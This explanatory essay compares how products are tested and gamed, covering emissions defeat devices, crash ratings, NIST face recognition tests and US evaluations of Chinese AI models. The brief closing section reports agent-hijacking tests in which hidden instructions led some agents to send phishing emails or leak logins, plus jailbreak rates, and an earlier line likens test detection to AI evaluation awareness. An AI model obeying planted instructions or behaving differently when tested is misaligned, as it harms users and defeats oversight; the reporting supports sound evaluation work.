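European fuel figures became inaccurate more gradually, in a way that resembles the cigarette case. The old European test was a gentle drive of about 11 km at an average of about 34 km/h, and its rules gave manufacturers considerable freedom in preparing the car. For example, they could choose favourable tyres and test with a fully charged battery. They also fitted systems that switch the engine off when the car stops, which saved more fuel in the test, where the car spent a lot of time standing still, than on a motorway.

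The International Council on Clean Transportation compared the official figures with fuel records from large numbers of drivers. Cars on the road used less than 10% more fuel than the official figures in 2001, but about 40% more by the middle of the 2010s. Over roughly the same period, the official average for new cars fell from about 170 to 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, a fall of nearly 30%. Adding 8% to the earlier figure and 40% to the later one gives 184 and 168 grams, a fall of only 9%. On this rough estimate, about two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur in actual driving.

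In September 2017 the European Union began to introduce a longer and faster laboratory test, and to require road tests for nitrogen oxides before new types of car could go on sale. Portable instruments measure the exhaust during a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through town, on country roads and on a motorway. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, which the EU later cut to about 1.5 times. Some of this allowance was for measurement error, since portable instruments are less accurate, but the rest was a concession to manufacturers.

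The new laboratory test narrowed the gap between official and actual fuel use but did not close it. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used about 20% more fuel than their official figures, based on readings from meters fitted in the cars when new.

### Drift and detection

A light cigarette has no way to detect whether a machine or a person is smoking it. The machine's reading is low because it takes small, infrequent puffs and leaves the filter's ventilation holes open. The FTC's test measured the wrong thing, and manufacturers gradually adapted their products to it. The same can happen whenever a test covers only part of how people use a product. Some car makers, for example, strengthened only the side of the car that a crash test struck.

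Volkswagen's cars had software that detected the official test and changed how they ran during it. The laboratory measured the right gas, and its result would have been a tolerable guide to emissions on the road if the cars had behaved the same way there. A more realistic schedule of speeds would not have helped for long, because engineers could have programmed the software to recognise that one too. Evaluation awareness in AI models raises the same kind of concern, that a model might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

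The two failures need different remedies. Light cigarettes would have scored just as well in a surprise test, so the FTC needed to measure something closer to what smokers took in, such as the cotinine in their blood. To catch a defeat device, a tester needs conditions that the car cannot recognise as a test, and should compare the results with those from the official test.

A tester that does not know which problem it has can change the test conditions a little at a time. Cigarette readings rise steadily as the puffs get bigger. A car with a defeat device may change abruptly in response to something that should hardly matter, such as a turn of the steering wheel. This method will not always identify the problem, because legitimate engine software also changes its settings with temperature and load, and manufacturers can argue that a sudden jump protects the engine.

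Road tests help with both problems because they are closer to normal driving and harder for software to recognise. But a European road test has rules about the route, temperature and altitude, and the car carries bulky instruments at the back. A manufacturer could still design for those conditions or try to detect them. Regulators therefore also need to buy or borrow some cars from ordinary owners and measure them outside the published limits.

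## Crash-test ratings in the United States and Europe

Crash testers also publish their methods in advance, and car makers design for the tests. Designing for the tests has worked much better with cars than with cigarettes, because a stronger passenger compartment protects people on the road as well as in the laboratory. Studies of real crashes mostly support the ratings, but makers have left weak spots in parts of the car that no test struck.

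### Three testing programmes

In the late 1970s the American safety standard for frontal crashes used a 30 mph test. Joan Claybrook, who then ran the road safety agency NHTSA, could not raise the speed, because the government had just issued a rule on airbags after ten years of dispute. In a speech published by the Australian road safety programme NRSPP, she recalled that her engineers suggested crashing cars at 35 mph anyway and giving the results to the public. The energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed, so a crash at 35 mph involves about 36% more energy than one at 30 mph. The engineers' suggestion became the New Car Assessment Program, which began testing in 1978.

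Small Japanese cars did worse than small American ones in the crash tests. Over lunch at a conference in Paris, Claybrook warned the Japanese makers that she would publish the results by make and model, and by the press conference in early 1979 they had prepared statements on how they were improving their cars. NHTSA then put the figures into a free booklet, and 450,000 viewers of one television show asked for a copy. The heads of the American car industry complained to the Secretary of Transportation, who scowled at Claybrook but let the programme continue. Claybrook is not a neutral witness to her own programme's success, but it did survive the change of government in which she lost her job. Her successor stopped the booklet but continued the tests.

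The US Department of Transportation pays for the whole programme. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by Congress's audit office, put the budget at $7.7 million for 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests in fiscal year 2004. NHTSA took the tests from its legal standards and ran them 5 mph faster. It normally invited public comment before changing the protocol. It bought basic versions of the cars from dealers, as a consumer would.

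American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which has rated cars in frontal crash tests since 1995 and in side crash tests since 2003. It also bought its cars from dealers, but it could change its tests whenever it liked. When it designed a side-impact barrier shaped like the front of a pickup or sport-utility vehicle, it told manufacturers and NHTSA before using it but gave them no part in the decision. Insurers pay for many of the injuries that bad cars cause, so their interest in a strict test is fairly close to the buyer's.

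In Europe, governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurers support Euro NCAP, which is neither a government agency nor part of the car industry. Each member pays for at least one car's tests a year, and manufacturers often pay for tests of their own models, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*. Euro NCAP sets its own protocol. GAO found that industry representatives could join the technical discussions, that the members voted on changes, and that no government had a veto.

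Euro NCAP gets some cars anonymously from dealers. According to its *The Car Selection Explained*, if a model is not on sale yet, staff may choose cars at random at the factory or draw vehicle numbers from a list that the manufacturer provides. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) forbids prototype parts to stop manufacturers from preparing special cars. If inspectors find one, Euro NCAP repeats the test and stops choosing cars from a list for the manufacturer's next two models. The laboratory also checks that the car has the latest software, and Euro NCAP publishes the version number.

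Early testing lets more buyers see a car's rating before they choose. When NHTSA published its brochure on 2004 models in February 2004, Americans had already bought more than 46% of the year's new vehicles. Manufacturers' money also helps Euro NCAP test many cars, and around 90% of new cars sold in Europe have a valid rating. The sponsor does not choose which version of the car to test. It usually chooses the laboratory, but a brand cannot use the same one more than three times in a row.

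The rules on retests are more questionable. If a car has an unexpected fault, the manufacturer can correct it, pay for another test and have the new result replace the old one. In return it must change production and update the cars already on the road. When a seat latch on the MG 3 failed in a test, MG redesigned the latch and took action over the cars it had already sold, according to Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025*. Repairs probably help owners more than an accurate record of the fault would, but a tester that lets results be replaced should publish both the old and new results. Euro NCAP did at least tell the public about the MG fault.

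### From a dummy to a star

Crash-test dummies carry sensors that record forces on the head, chest and other parts of the body. A dummy cannot be injured, so researchers use experiments with biological specimens and investigations of real crashes to estimate what the same forces would do to a person.

For the frontal star rating that GAO described, NHTSA used two readings from each dummy. One was the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), a number that depends on how sharply the head slows down and for how long. The other was the deceleration of the chest in *g*, multiples of the acceleration due to gravity. NHTSA turned each reading into the probability of a severe injury, meaning at least level 4 on a scale where level 6 is untreatable:

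- Head: 1 / (1 + exp(5.02 − 0.00351 × HIC))
- Chest: 1 / (1 + exp(5.55 − 0.0693 × chest *g*))

Suppose the driver dummy in an invented car has an HIC of 600 and a chest reading of 45 *g*. The formulas give a 5.1% chance of a severe head injury and an 8.1% chance of a severe chest injury. NHTSA added the two chances and subtracted their product, to avoid counting people with both injuries twice, which gives about a 12.8% chance of at least one of these injuries. A car got five stars for a chance of up to 10%, four for up to 20%, three for up to 35% and two for up to 45%, so this car gets four. If a better seat belt cut the chest reading to 36 *g*, the combined chance would drop to 9.4% and the driver's rating would rise to five stars.

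The legal limits at the time were an HIC of 1,000 and a chest reading of 60 *g*. Together they give a chance of about 34%, close to the boundary between two and three stars. So a three-star car was roughly one that could have met the legal limits at the higher speed.

The formula ignored the legs, neck and pelvis, although NHTSA measured some of these. NHTSA put a "Safety Concern" on its website when such a reading was very high or a door flew open. GAO counted more than 140 warnings since the 1990 models, including 36 for vehicles with four or five stars. European testers also inspected the wrecked car and deducted points if, for example, the steering column had moved too far towards the driver. NHTSA refused to do this because two inspectors might disagree. That is a fair objection, but as a result a car could get five stars in a test that would probably have broken the driver's thigh.

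The side-impact ratings differed even more. IIHS gave 27 vehicles its lowest grade, "Poor", mostly because they had no side airbags. NHTSA gave 21 of the same 27 four or five stars. NHTSA's barrier was about the height of a small car's front and usually hit the strong sill under the door, and NHTSA did not count head injuries in the side rating. Neither body had measured badly, but IIHS's protocol was more useful to anyone likely to be hit by a pickup. By then, pickups, minivans and sport-utility vehicles made up about 37% of American vehicles.

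### The Rover 100 and the Volvo S40

Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small cars, on 4 February 1997, according to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*. The highest possible rating was four stars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three. The Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Vauxhall Corsa and Renault Clio got two, and the Rover 100, a popular car in Britain, got one. The crash threw the Rover's dashboard and steering column at the dummy, so the airbag was of little use, according to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*.

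Leading manufacturers attacked the tests and argued that no car could get four stars, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. They also complained that they would have to build cars like battering rams, according to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP*. Five months later, the Volvo S40 got four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so (Euro NCAP, 1997). Nobody can design a new car in five months, so Volvo must have done most of the work before Euro NCAP published anything, which means at least one manufacturer was already close to four stars when the industry called them impossible.

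Sales of the Rover 100 collapsed, and Rover withdrew the car about six months after the result. The 100 was already an old design, a version of the 1980 Austin Metro, and the bad rating may only have hastened its withdrawal. The four cars with two stars stayed on sale. Even so, few product tests have had such a quick and visible effect, and photographs of the crushed Rover probably hurt sales more than the one-star rating did.

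### Stars and real injuries

Better scores alone do not show that fewer people get hurt. GAO considered the American programme a success partly because average ratings had risen, reaching 4.6 stars for drivers in frontal crashes by 2004. Cigarette tar readings also improved, without a matching fall in harm to smokers. Comparing ratings with injuries and deaths in real crashes gives better evidence, but this is difficult because highly rated cars are often newer and heavier, and their owners may drive more carefully.

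NHTSA's frontal test is equivalent to a collision with an identical car, so its ratings are comparable only between cars of similar weight. If a 1,000 kg car and a 2,000 kg car collide head-on, each at 35 mph, and stay together, the wreckage moves at about 12 mph in the heavy car's direction. The light car's velocity changes by about 47 mph and the heavy car's by about 23 mph. In this collision, a light car with five stars may protect its occupants less well than a heavy car with three.

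In the early 1990s Congress asked NHTSA how well its tests matched real crashes. *The New Car Assessment Program* (1994) condenses the agency's reply, which included comparisons of test results with real crashes. Charles Kahane, an NHTSA statistician, studied fatal head-on collisions between two cars whose drivers had both worn seat belts. Because both drivers were in the same crash, differences in how fast or carelessly people drive mattered much less than in a comparison of death rates. Kahane adjusted for the weight of the cars and the drivers' age and sex. When the cars weighed the same, the driver of the car with a good score was 20 to 25% less likely to die than the driver of the car with a poor score.

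Swedish researchers used a similar method to check Euro NCAP's stars. Suppose both drivers are injured in 40 two-car crashes, only the driver of the highly rated car in 60, and only the other driver in 100. Dividing the number of injured drivers in the highly rated cars by the number in the other cars gives (40 + 60) / (40 + 100), or 0.71, so the risk of injury is 29% lower in the highly rated car. The calculation doesn't need crashes in which nobody is hurt, which is useful because the police often never hear about them.

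With this method, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall found in 2002 that people in cars with three or four stars had about a 30% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than people in cars with two stars or no rating. They found no such link for minor injuries. In 2010, they and Anders Kullgren found that people in five-star cars had a 10% lower risk of any injury than people in two-star cars, a 23% lower risk of serious or fatal injury, and a 68% lower risk of death, though with a wide margin of error. A stronger link with more serious injuries makes sense for a test designed around severe crashes.

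IIHS researchers found a similarly large difference for side crashes in 2011. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, they found that drivers of vehicles rated "Good" were 70% less likely than drivers of vehicles rated "Poor" to die when something hit the driver's side. The study included only vehicles with side airbags, so the presence of airbags does not explain the difference.

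These studies are good evidence that the ratings reflect safety on real roads, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused cars to become safer. Five-star cars are mostly newer than two-star cars, and the European Union began to require crash tests of new types of car in 1998, only a year after Euro NCAP's first results. The AA, one of Euro NCAP's founders, credits the programme with helping to save more than 78,000 lives in Europe in 20 years. Some of those people would surely have survived without the ratings, because of the new law or because engineers already knew how to build safer cars.

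The severity of the tests is another problem. Crashes about as violent as the American frontal test accounted for less than 9% of severe injuries to belted occupants between 1994 and 2015. A maker can tune a seat belt and airbag for the test, and may make them too stiff for the milder crashes that cause most severe injuries. The Swedish results suggest that cars with good ratings are still safer, but they come from comparing cars several stars apart. They provide little evidence about whether a car that barely earned a fifth star is safer than one that narrowly missed it.

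### The untested side of the car

In 2012 IIHS introduced a harder frontal test, the *small-overlap* test, in which only 25% of the car's width hits the barrier, at 40 mph. Nearly every new car had been doing well for years in its older test, which used a 40% overlap. The new test reproduces what happens when the front corner of a car hits a tree or another vehicle, and the impact bypasses the main structure meant to absorb it.

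Vehicles did badly at first. In 2013, 11 of 13 small sport-utility vehicles received a "Marginal" or "Poor" rating, according to Cars.com. Toyota promised to improve the score of its RAV4, which was among the worst. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that by 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a "Good" rating.

IIHS had always run its crash tests on the driver's side, because cars often carry no passenger. For the 2016 study, it crash-tested the passenger side of seven small sport-utility vehicles that were all rated "Good" on the driver's side.

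| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the RAV4, the wreckage pushed up to 13 inches further into the passenger's space than into the driver's, and the door came open. In the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers, only these two vehicles looked different on the two sides. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical but also gave way much more on the passenger's side. IIHS thought their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side, which nobody could have seen without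 crashing the car.

Some of the asymmetry has causes other than designing for the test. The brackets for the pedals and steering wheel also brace the driver's footwell, and the small differences in the Tucson and CR-V could have come from ordinary variation between tests. But IIHS also ran its older 40% test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Other countries, including ones that drive on the left, used that test too, so makers selling worldwide had to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and it had previously run it only on the left side. The RAV4 protected its passenger well in the older test but badly in the small-overlap test.

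This was a milder form of designing for the test than the Volkswagen case, because drivers were safer. IIHS had encouraged makers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. It hoped they would improve the passenger side later, but several had not. The omission mattered because more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

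IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. A vehicle needed at least an "Acceptable" rating there to earn the institute's top award in 2018, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018). In the April 2018 tests, five of seven small sport-utility vehicles earned a "Good" rating, compared with one of seven in 2016. The comparison is rough because the two groups were not the same vehicles. Ford had strengthened only the driver's side of the Escape for 2017, and the vehicle got a "Poor" rating for passenger protection, according to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018).

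By testing just seven cars in a condition it had not tested before, IIHS learned more about how carmakers had achieved their ratings than it could have by repeating the published test. The check was inexpensive, and it worked because nobody had told the carmakers to prepare for it.

### Tightening the tests on a timetable

A successful rating scheme gradually becomes less useful. By 2004, over 95% of the vehicles that NHTSA newly tested for frontal and side crashes got four or five stars, so buyers could hardly tell them apart and manufacturers had little left to gain. Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA’s New Car Assessment Program* (2019) still criticized this "starflation". NHTSA had announced a large upgrade in 2015 but had not adopted it by 2019, because it tended to change the legal standards before inviting comments on the ratings, and because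 new administrations had other priorities. It adopted a smaller revision in late 2024, with new ratings for driver-assistance systems.

Euro NCAP has also had a problem with too many high marks. Under the protocol it used from 2023 to 2025, 118 of 166 cars (71%) got five stars and only seven got fewer than four. But it now revises its requirements every three years and announces them in advance. Euro NCAP (2025) called the 2026 revision its largest since 2009. The new scheme has four stages: Safe Driving, which includes driver monitoring and speed assistance; Crash Avoidance, which includes automatic braking; Crash Protection; and Post-Crash Safety, which covers rescue. Testers also drive the cars on ordinary roads, partly because drivers complained about irritating warnings.

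A car needs a minimum percentage in every stage, so a high score in one cannot make up for a low score in another. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) raises two of the minimums in steps. The table compares the five-star requirements with the scores of the CUPRA Raval, a small electric car whose results Euro NCAP (2026) published in September.

| Stage | Five stars in 2026 | In 2027 | From 2028 | Raval, standard | Raval with optional Safety Pack |
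|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | 60% | 70% | 80% | 58% | 72% |
| Crash Avoidance | 70% | 80% | 80% | 66% | 77% |
| Crash Protection | 80% | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Post-Crash Safety | 80% | 80% | 80% | 95% | 95% |

The standard Raval falls short of the five-star threshold in two stages, Crash Avoidance by four points and Safe Driving by two. Euro NCAP lets a car use up to five spare points from one stage to make up a shortfall in a neighbouring one, so spare points from Crash Protection could cover the shortfall in Crash Avoidance. Safe Driving's only neighbour is Crash Avoidance, which has no spare points. The Raval therefore gets four stars, or five with the pack. Euro NCAP also has a rule much like Stiftung Warentest's downgrades. A car with a "red" result for a vital part of the body, such as the driver's chest, cannot get five stars whatever its totals.

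Carmakers like advance notice because they need years to redesign a car. In 2005 some complained to GAO that European testers had given them only six months' warning of certain changes. A timetable also lets the tester set a standard that few cars can meet yet, without arguing every year over whether it is possible. Manufacturers adapted quickly to the 2026 rules. Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) reports that the first two cars tested, a BMW and a Zeekr, both got five stars. Three of the four cars tested in September also got five.

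The disadvantage is that makers can rush to get a rating before the rules change. Euro NCAP tested 41 cars in 2024 and 108 in 2025, and it gave the approaching 2026 protocol as one reason for the increase. Some of those cars will have five-star ratings they might not have earned a few months later. A buyer comparing two ratings needs to know the year of each, but advertisements tend to show the stars much larger than the date.

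If the September cars had faced the 2028 minimums with the same scores, all three five-star cars would have got four stars, and the standard Raval would have got three. Makers will presumably have improved their cars by then, which is the purpose of announcing the minimums now. Smy (2026) reports in *Zeekr X being used to assess tougher 2029 safety standards for alerts* that Euro NCAP and its Australasian counterpart have already begun experimental crash tests for the 2029 protocol. The first car they crashed had held a five-star Australasian rating since 2024.

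## Face recognition tests with named vendors

Developers who enter face recognition software in NIST's tests know the rules but never see the photographs, whereas carmakers know the speed and the barrier before a crash test. NIST publishes the results under the developers' names, although it rarely named brands when it was the National Bureau of Standards. These tests are the closest precedent for what state AI institutes now do, and the American institute is part of NIST.

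NIST called the programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test from 1999 until July 2023, when it separated the face recognition tests from tests of other kinds of face analysis, such as age estimation. The recognition tests are now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. NIST says they are meant to help US agencies decide where and how to use the technology.

### Sealed software and hidden photographs

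NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) requires developers to submit their software as an encrypted, compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. Developers cannot enter anonymously, and NIST publishes all the results. They can withdraw only until NIST receives the software, so they cannot pull out after seeing a bad score. They also promise not to bring any claim over the test against NIST or the rest of the government. The makers of AD-X2 and the Samurai never signed such an agreement, but a face recognition company that dislikes the terms can choose not to take part.

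NIST keeps the photographs as a *hidden test set*, which it withholds from developers so that they cannot tune their products to it. Before the real test, NIST runs the program on a separate set of images to check that the program gives the same output as on the developer's own computer. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that the program may not learn from the photographs or contact a server. If NIST catches a program trying to contact a server, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes the organisation's reports.

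Keeping the test photographs secret does not completely prevent tuning, because every published score gives the developer a little information about them. A developer could submit many variants and keep the one that scores best, which might be better only on those photographs. To slow this down and save computing time, NIST accepts only one entry from each developer every four months.

The photographs come largely from government files, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) lists six kinds, including visa photos, mugshots, selfies and images of child exploitation. NIST does not give out samples of the child exploitation images and warns developers that possessing such images is illegal in most countries.

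### Two kinds of error

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and a score at or above it counts as a match. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that count as matches. The *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that do not count as matches.

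Suppose a tester compares 100,000 pairs of photographs of different people and 1,000 pairs of the same person (the numbers are invented).

| Threshold | False matches | False match rate | False non-matches | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 70 | 10 | 0.01% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 80 | 1 | 0.001% | 20 | 2% |

A higher threshold rejects more impostors but also more legitimate users. Any program can reach a false match rate of zero by rejecting everybody, so neither the false match rate nor the false non-match rate means much alone. Vendors also use different scales for their scores. NIST therefore sets each program's threshold to produce the same false match rate, as Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* explains, and then compares the false non-match rates.

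This describes *one-to-one* matching, which checks whether you are the person in your passport. In *one-to-many* matching, the software searches a database for a face. A search for someone who is not in the database should find nobody, but each person on file gives the software another chance to make a false match.

### Rankings by vendor and version

NIST began accepting one-to-one software continuously in 2017 and one-to-many software in 2018. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017), an early report from the continuing test, covered only three algorithms: two from Dermalog and one from N-Tech Lab. By September 2022, 296 developers had submitted 814 one-to-one algorithms.

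Each result shows the vendor's name and a three-digit version number, which rises by one with every submission. The numbering avoids a problem product testers face when manufacturers change a product but keep its name. The main results page normally lists a developer's two newest versions, even if an older one was more accurate.

NIST's one-to-many leaderboard has separate tables for different uses, and NIST gives no overall grade. Some tables use a high threshold, which suits aircraft boarding, where staff rarely check a match. Others use no threshold and measure whether the right person appears near the top of the list, which suits police investigations, where someone will review the candidates. Readers can pick the table that fits their purpose without accepting NIST's view of how to weigh one kind of error against another.

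Vendors can also choose which results table to advertise. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that in the one-to-many results of February 2023, Idemia led one mugshot category with 99.88% of faces correctly matched, while CloudWalk, Sensetime and NEC each led others. Four companies could therefore truthfully advertise a first place. NIST requires any company that uses its results to state that the results are not an endorsement.

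The tests and the advertising continued in 2026. In January a new version of Entrust's algorithm rose from 289th to 178th in one category. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* presented this as good news. The March update included the first entries from Iris ID and the Vietnamese company FPT Telecom, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. In August IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in the one-to-many test.

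### The 2019 demographic study

A face recognition algorithm can have a good overall score and still perform very differently across groups of people. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers for such differences. It used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from police mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings.

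False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter, though the study did not investigate causes.

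The study used the same threshold for everyone when testing each algorithm, as nearly all real systems do. Many academic studies had instead adjusted the threshold for each group to make false match rates equal, and so hid the larger problem, which was that false match rates differed between groups.

Some of the best one-to-many algorithms did much better. Differences in false matches were too small to detect in algorithms from Idemia, NEC and a few other developers, and on many measures NEC's was the most accurate NIST had evaluated. NIST concluded that the most equitable algorithms also ranked among the most accurate. However, this part of the study used only FBI mugshots, 1.6 million of them, so it is weak evidence of how those algorithms would have performed on visa applicants from around the world.

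Defenders of the technology emphasized this finding. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology think tank ITIF, argued that the most accurate algorithms showed no significant bias, citing 17 one-to-one algorithms with false non-match rates of at most 0.49% for black women and 0.85% for white men. But NIST's main result concerned false matches, and Grother and colleagues had already complained that most reports looked only at false non-matches.

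A trade body had a better argument. Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* pointed out that a large multiple of a tiny rate can still be tiny. Only four of the 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. That is reassuring if the software unlocks a phone, but much less so if it searches a database. With a false match rate of 0.003%, a search through 10,000 people who are not the person in the photograph has a 1 − (1 − 0.00003)^10,000 chance of at least one false match, or about 26%. If the rate is ten times higher for some group, the chance is about 95%. (The formula assumes that the software compares the face with each person separately, which some algorithms do not.)

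These results describe software at least seven years old. NIST had been giving developers demographic results since 2017, but it thought their main incentive was still to reduce false non-matches overall. It planned to report accuracy in a way that would push them towards equal false match rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, now covers 50 groups defined by region of birth, age and sex. For each one-to-one algorithm, it lists the best and worst false match rates across these groups and the ratio between the two rates.

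Some algorithms still show large differences between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example from one-to-many searches in which false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for East European women. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for East European women. Part of the difference comes from the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. If people mostly resemble others from their own group, an East Asian woman had about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match as an East European woman. That could explain all of a threefold difference, but it would leave a difference of about 60 times unexplained in the first example.

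### What the tests leave out

Entry is voluntary, so the rankings omit any company that doesn't take part. In 2020 the head of Rank One, a competitor, noted that several prominent vendors had not entered the one-to-one test for three or more years. Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics* reports that he advised buyers to avoid them. He stood to gain from that advice, but buyers have little besides a company's absence to judge it by when it doesn't enter.

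NIST also does not test finished products. Its terms require the software to be stable but not to be on sale, so a vendor could submit a version made for the test. NIST limits how long the software may take and publishes its speed, which makes it harder to win with a program too slow to sell. These measures are still a much weaker safeguard than Euro NCAP's rule against prototype parts or buying a car from a dealer. The 2019 study advised system owners to test the algorithm they actually use, with their own images.

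The test photographs may also differ from those a system will process in use. The 2019 study used no pictures from the internet or surveillance video, and one critic said that NIST's results "don't translate to everyday scenarios". NIST replied that it had found demographic differences even in good photographs, and that some government agencies had worked to ensure that the photographs they use in practice are good. This reply is reasonable for passport control but not for shops. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance purposes for five years, and reported that the chain's system had generated thousands of false matches.

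### Gender Shades and the companies it named

Academic auditors can test a company's service without the company entering it, if they can use the service like any other customer. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The services guessed whether a face was male or female, which is a different task from recognising a person. The test photographs showed members of parliament from African and European countries, and were better balanced by sex and skin type than earlier collections.

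The auditors sent each company the paper without the companies' names in December 2017 and published it with the names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the percentage of faces that each service misclassified.

| Company | Named in first audit | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
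|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |

IBM reported a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.46%, from its own version of the test. The auditors had counted every answer, but IBM counted only those in which its software was at least 99% confident, which cut the reported error by about four-fifths.

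The audit very likely caused some of the improvement. All three named companies released new versions within about six months of getting the paper, and IBM took 66 days. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. The largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, for whom the audit had found the highest error rates. In August 2018, the two companies outside the first audit still had error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

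The evidence that naming itself made the difference is weaker. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. There were only five companies, and the auditors did not choose at random which ones to name. Besides the publicity, the named companies also received an early copy of the findings about their own products. To separate the two effects, auditors would have to send some companies their results privately without publishing them.

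Kairos responded publicly to the first audit, writing that face recognition providers had a responsibility to act on the research. Yet in August 2018 its service still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Knowing about the problem was apparently not enough for Kairos to fix it by then, though it was also a much smaller company than IBM or Microsoft.

The improvement may also have been narrower than the figures suggest. The auditors had not released their photographs, but the paper explained how to rebuild the set, so a company could have tuned its service to similar pictures. A service that gets better at guessing gender does not necessarily get better at recognising faces. NIST's study, published 16 months after the second audit's tests, still found large differences in false matches across most of the industry.

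In June 2020, during large protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law governing the technology. The audits had given campaigners evidence against these companies, but the timing suggests the protests mattered more.

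## The US government's evaluations of Chinese AI models

NIST names every developer that enters its face recognition tests and publishes their scores, wherever they are based. By contrast, its AI testing centre, CAISI, issued six assessments of particular models from September 2025 to September 2026, all of them about models from Chinese companies. American models appeared only for comparison.

These companies release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI could usually get a model without its maker's help, much as Consumer Reports buys the products it tests.

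### DeepSeek and what the Secretary made of it

The first assessment, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, appeared on 30 September 2025. It covers three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI tested them on 19 *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and other agencies.

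DeepSeek's worst results were on security. An *agent* is a model that can use tools, such as an email account, to carry out a task. In a *hijacking* test, the tester hides malicious instructions in the material the agent reads and checks whether the agent follows them. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than agents running on the best American models. In simulations, some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or gave away login details. The announcement included only the ratio, so the average rates could have been 96% and 8%, or 12% and 1%. The American average must have been about 8% or less, since no rate can exceed 100%.

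CAISI also reported results for a common *jailbreak*, a trick of phrasing to get round a model's refusals. With it, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models answered 8%.

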